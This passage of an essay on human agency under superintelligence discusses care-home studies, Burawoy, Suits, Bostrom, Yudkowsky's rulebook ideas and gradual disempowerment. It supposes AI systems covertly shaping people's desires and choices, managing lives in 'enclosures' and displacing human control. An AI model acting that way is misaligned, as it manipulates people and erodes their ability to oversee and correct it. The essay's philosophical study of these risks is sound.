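Rodin and Langer's 1977 follow-up reported the difference in deaths as clearly significant, but a later correction described it as only marginally significant. If the talks had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9 times in 100. The experiment also compared only two floors, so a flu outbreak on one of them could have looked like an effect of choice. The World Database of Happiness entry *Langer & Rodin (1976)* lists 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%.

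Other research supports this. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes a home that adopted a more homelike routine and then had fewer adverse health events. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67* found that older people who felt more in control were less likely to die over the next 11 years. But poor health can make people feel less in control, so it's hard to tell how much of this link is due to control itself.

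Richard Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) followed up Schulz's earlier study of forty people in a retirement home, in which students visited some of the residents. One group chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted, one only knew the times in advance, one got surprise visits and one got none. While the visits continued, the first two groups did about equally well, and better than the others. Two to three and a half years later, these two groups had lost the benefits and declined sharply, while the others had stayed roughly the same.

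The visits ended when the study did, whereas Langer and Rodin's residents could go on thinking of themselves as responsible for their own days. With so few people, nobody can be sure this explains the different results, but the results suggest that a small area of choice can do people good, and that giving it and then taking it away may do harm.

These studies measured how residents fared, not how much control they had over running the home. The administrator decided that they could choose plants and film nights but not the budget or the staff. A superintelligence could presumably work out how much responsibility each person needs to stay healthy. The power Tocqueville described might then have lively, long-lived subjects while still deciding which activities were open to them.

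### The machine shop and the golf course

A person can also be completely absorbed in a game that mainly serves someone else. The sociologist Michael Burawoy described one in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), based on his work as a machine operator in an engine factory near Chicago in 1974 and 1975. The factory set a standard output for each job and paid a bonus for anything above it. If the standard was 20 parts an hour, an operator who made 15 still got the basic wage, and one who made 28 earned 40% more.

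The workers turned this into a game they called "making out". They saved up finished parts on good days to hand in on bad ones, and took it easy on jobs where the bonus was out of reach. They also stopped at 140% of the standard, because management might raise the standard if they went higher. Burawoy was a Marxist who had expected to see through the game, but he was soon racing for his bonus like everyone else. He argued that people can't play a game and question its rules at the same time, so playing it led workers to consent to the system that set the rules.

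Burawoy may have exaggerated how far this went. Someone who doesn't question the rules during a shift can still question them at a union meeting. The game was also partly the workers' own, since they set the 140% ceiling, which kept some of their effort back from management. But his experience does show that being absorbed in an activity is poor evidence about who shaped it or who gains from it.

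The philosopher Bernard Suits gave a reason not to despise games for being unnecessary. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she uses a club because she wants to play golf, and golf wouldn't exist without the rule against carrying. The machine operators hadn't chosen their obstacles this way, because they needed the wages.

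Suits thought that people in a utopia where machines did all the work would spend their lives playing games. A man might build houses there even though anyone could have one just by asking. But Suits's main character, a grasshopper who talks philosophy, suspects that many people would find life hardly worth living if they came to believe their lives were only games.

### Purposes that only a person can serve

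In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks which purposes would survive if technology could do everything else. He points out that people would lose more than paid work, because much of our leisure also has a practical purpose. Someone who runs to keep fit could take a pill instead. Someone studying Italian could have the language put directly into their brain. Parents might find that a machine was better at bringing up their children. People could still do all these things, but they would lose one of their reasons for doing them, just as Ruth lost a reason to sit up with her apricots once a controller repaired every failure.

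Bostrom thinks a good deal would be left for people. They could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves goals, as climbers do, and have purposes that depend on other people. Suppose Lena wants a birthday cake that her brother has baked. A machine can bake a better cake, but she still needs her brother to get the one she wants. Promises, family traditions and duties to the dead work in a similar way.

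A whole society might be organized around such requests, as much of sport already is, since nobody needs anyone to run a marathon. However, a superintelligence could supply these purposes too, so people could have real purposes without deciding what they do. If it had quietly encouraged Lena to want a home-made cake so that her brother would have something to do, his purpose would be real and Lena would be glad of the cake, but the superintelligence would have decided how he spent his afternoon.

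### The $250 and the million

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, is more concerned with who determines the outcome. He imagines a very powerful AI whose goal is for him to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, so it gives him $250 and leaves.

He seems to have made 99.975% of the money. But if the AI had predicted that he would do nothing, it would have given him the whole million. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI which handed him a flat million and let him add to it would help him more and constrain him less:

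| He earns | AI tops him up to $1,000,000 | AI gives $250 whatever he earns | AI gives $1,000,000 whatever he earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,250 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If the AI makes up the difference between a person's earnings and a set income, working doesn't change how much the person ends up with. If it gives a fixed sum regardless of earnings, every dollar the person earns is an extra dollar.

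If a man earns $999,750, an AI that tops up his income to $1 million and an AI that gives him a fixed $250 do the same thing. This bothered Yudkowsky, because his preference between the two seemed to depend on how the AI had reasoned rather than on anything it did. A reader of *Free to Optimize* suggested a simpler explanation, that the preference depends on what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less. That seems right, and it makes the difference easier to check, since one can compare what the AI does for people who work different amounts.

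The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether Yudkowsky meant that two people in identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said yes, if "fun" means what is valuable in a life. He thought it mattered whether the person you love is real, even if you would never find out. Someone who thinks only experiences matter will disagree and have no reason to mind being topped up in secret.

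Yudkowsky also worried that people stop trying when they know help is coming, as some children with huge trust funds do. A flat million would not solve this problem. He therefore preferred an AI that improved the rules of the world and otherwise left people alone. People pray to gods because a god might make an exception for them, but gravity has no exceptions, so people learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough for people to learn and use in this way, an idea another reader traced to Hayek.

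One objection was that rules good enough to prevent terrible harm might be too complicated for anyone to follow. Yudkowsky replied that people would need to understand only the rules, not the reasoning that produced them, and suggested that a person should be able to read the entire law in a month. The retirement-home visits give his reply a little support, since residents who only knew when visitors were coming did as well as those who chose the times.

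### Domains and enclosures

The essay *The Solved World* (2026) rejects arrangements like this even if the superintelligence behind them is perfectly benevolent. It welcomes relief from disease and poverty but not the management of whole lives, and admits that nobody can say in advance where relief ends and management begins. It argues that people live in enclosures, however large and comfortable, if a superior intelligence decides which parts of life to leave to them and how difficult those parts should be. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold similarly worry that machines morally better than we are might restrict people so skilfully that nobody noticed, leaving everyone in "a well-curated moral zoo".

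*The Solved World* compares people in such a world to a slave with a generous master, much as Pettit does. The comparison supports the claim that these people would be dominated, but the essay's further conclusion, that human agency wouldn't exist in such a world at all, seems too strong. A government can draw the boundary of a national park without deciding which path anyone takes through it. The walkers choose their own paths, though they have no protection if the government shrinks the park.

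The essay also expresses doubt that people could sensibly limit a system that understood their flourishing better than they did. But a patient can sensibly refuse an operation without knowing more medicine than the surgeon. It would be much harder to enforce a refusal against a system that could easily override it.

Some people don't see what protections they would lose if a superintelligence governed them. In the forum discussion *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, one commenter would rather have a friendly AI make the big decisions than "some corrupt/flawed group of human officials", since he wouldn't be making them in either case. He has a point about the big decisions, but he has some protections under human officials: they have to win elections, they make laws for millions of people they can't predict, and he can usually move somewhere else. He might miss those protections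 even if the AI governed better.

### Choosing not to look

Another commenter in the same discussion imagined an AI that limited its ability to predict people, out of respect for those who disliked feeling that their choices were predetermined. How much control would the AI give up by doing so?

Suppose a superintelligence can put each of 1,000 people under rule A or rule B. 200 would farm under either rule, 400 only under A, 100 only under B, and 300 under neither. If the superintelligence knows which group each person belongs to, it can decide whether 500 of them farm, and can get any number of farmers from 200 to 700. If it knows only the totals, it can't choose who farms, but it can still get roughly any number from 300 to 600 by putting a random sample of the right size under rule A and everyone else under rule B. A superintelligence that declines to predict individuals therefore still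 has a good deal of control over how many people farm, even though it leaves each person free.

Hayek's lawmakers also had no way to find out what they didn't know, whereas a superintelligence could find out whenever it chose. Anonymous marking is a better guarantee of fairness if someone other than the examiner keeps the names hidden. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls for evolving external limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, partly because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond their control if it were far beyond their understanding. If such limits held, people wouldn't have to trust a superintelligence to remain ignorant by choice, though they would have to trust whoever enforced the limits.

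### Binding itself to a short rulebook

A superintelligence that bound itself to general rules would have limited control over people's decisions, even if it could predict everyone perfectly. Suppose the rulebook consists of twenty yes-or-no choices, such as whether shops may open on Sundays, and applies equally to everyone. There are 2²⁰ possible rulebooks, or about a million. If 21 people each have a yes-or-no decision to make, their decisions can combine in more than two million ways, so there aren't enough rulebooks to produce every combination. The superintelligence can therefore dictate at most twenty such decisions. In a town of a thousand people, it would have to accept whatever the other 980 decided.

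A short rulebook protects most people by limiting the superintelligence's reach, regardless of what it knows. This gives Yudkowsky's proposal for a readable law a second advantage, which he didn't mention.

The protection has gaps. The superintelligence could use its twenty choices on the decisions that matter most, such as who becomes president. If it can rewrite the rulebook every week, it gets twenty more choices each time, so the rules have to be stable as well as short. They also must not refer to later instructions, because a rule like "Everyone must do what their screen tells them" is short and applies equally to all, but would give the superintelligence control over everything people do.

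Somebody also has to make the superintelligence keep its own rules, which leads back to the regress of guarantors. One way out is for the superintelligence to disappear. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that a beneficial superintelligence should set up better rules, fade into the background, and vanish when nobody needed it any more. It then couldn't change the rules or make exceptions, but it also couldn't stop an asteroid or a rival superintelligence with worse intentions.

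A superintelligence that left the world wouldn't necessarily undo the control it had already exercised. In Mele's example, the goddess Diana makes Ernie's zygote so that he will later bring about an event she has chosen, and she never has to intervene again. Similarly, if a superintelligence worked out what everyone would do under each possible set of rules and chose the set whose history it liked best, leaving afterward wouldn't change that history. It would give up control by leaving only if it had chosen the rules without predicting people's actions that far ahead, or for reasons that didn't depend on its predictions.

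### Permitting a result and aiming at it

One might object that a superintelligence can't really leave anyone alone. Suppose it knows that Tom will marry next spring and be divorced within four years unless it warns him, and it says nothing. It knew what its silence would lead to and could have prevented it with almost no effort, so it seems to have chosen his divorce as surely as if it had arranged the wedding.

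The usual reply is that aiming at a result differs from permitting it. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt, but she isn't trying to hurt anyone and would be pleased if it didn't. As with the restaurant owner's soup, the test is whether the superintelligence would have acted differently if Tom had been going to call off the wedding. If it would still have kept quiet, then Tom decided whether he got married.

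This reply seems right about control, but it doesn't free the superintelligence from blame. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown didn't decide that he should swim, but she is still to blame. A decent superintelligence would step in to prevent at least some disasters, and people would then do only what it was willing to allow. How much this matters depends on how much it allows. If it would have accepted nineteen of the twenty lives open to Tom, it has ruled out only one, but if it would have accepted only two nearly identical ones, he has hardly any say.

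The reply also assumes that something counts as leaving people alone. When a new town needs a school and the superintelligence must choose the language of its lessons, every option shapes what the children will do, and the superintelligence can foresee how. It could toss a coin, follow a rule adopted before it knew the results, or ask the people who live there. Asking them would give the parents more control than a coin toss, provided the superintelligence didn't also arrange how they voted.

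### Losing the domain to competition

So far this section has treated the superintelligence as a single controller that could decide to hold back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose their influence without any such controller. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did the work more cheaply, workers would lose most of their income and have less influence over the economy through what they buy.

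In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that gives his own views rather than his employer's, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and invest the money. If its human managers only slow it down, they have a strong incentive to give up control, and so do their competitors. Ball makes a similar point about governments in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026). Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them and workers to pay taxes. A government with robot soldiers and revenue from data centres would need neither, and people would have much less bargaining power.

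Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If people receive all the income in an economy today, and its output then grows fifty times while their income only doubles, their share falls to 4%. They would live better than ever, but nearly everything the economy did would be for something other than people. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them.

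None of these firms has to want power over anyone. Like the forty bakers who each turned away the same stranger, they could leave people with few options without anyone having decided to. The enclosure objection doesn't apply, because nobody built an enclosure. Self-binding doesn't help much either, because a company that binds itself to keep people in charge may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

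Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflicts, political movements and changes of mind that would probably get in the way. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and organise, and answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, weakening the resistance. Recent events offer some support to each side. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, so companies don't always give in to competitive pressure. It also says shared standards are needed because it makes such decisions without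 knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

Jedlička is surely right that people won't just watch, but a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. If AI replaces workers gradually, they will gradually lose the power to stop it, so the conflict he expects would have to come early to do much good.

Collective resistance could also put a market that nobody controls under a single controller that people couldn't easily replace. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* (2026), in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, reports that Ball suggested restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. It objects that this would create a monopoly run at everyone else's expense.

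### Forecasts and philosophical claims

Several of these disagreements are about what will happen. Nobody knows whether one system will set the conditions everywhere or many will compete, or whether politics will move faster than markets. Today's best models are poor at predicting individual lives, and although a superintelligence would surely do better, we don't know by how much. The claim that people would decline in a managed world is also a forecast, and the evidence for it comes largely from a few small studies of people in care homes.

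Other premises would remain in dispute even if we knew exactly what AI would do. Pettit and his critics would still disagree about whether a superintelligence that never interfered made anyone unfree. A better brain scanner couldn't answer Ord's question about identical brain states. The difference between aiming at an outcome and permitting it doesn't depend on how capable machines become, and neither does Suits's claim that an unnecessary obstacle can be worth overcoming.

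People often conflate the two kinds of claim. Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes Elon Musk's prediction that AI will be in charge in the long run, because it's hard to imagine humans being in charge of something that vastly exceeds the sum of their intelligence. His forecast that AI will become that intelligent doesn't imply that it must be in charge, since people have often taken orders from rulers less clever than themselves. Even if AI systems did run the economy and the state, it would take a further argument to show that they also decided what Lena's brother did with his afternoon.
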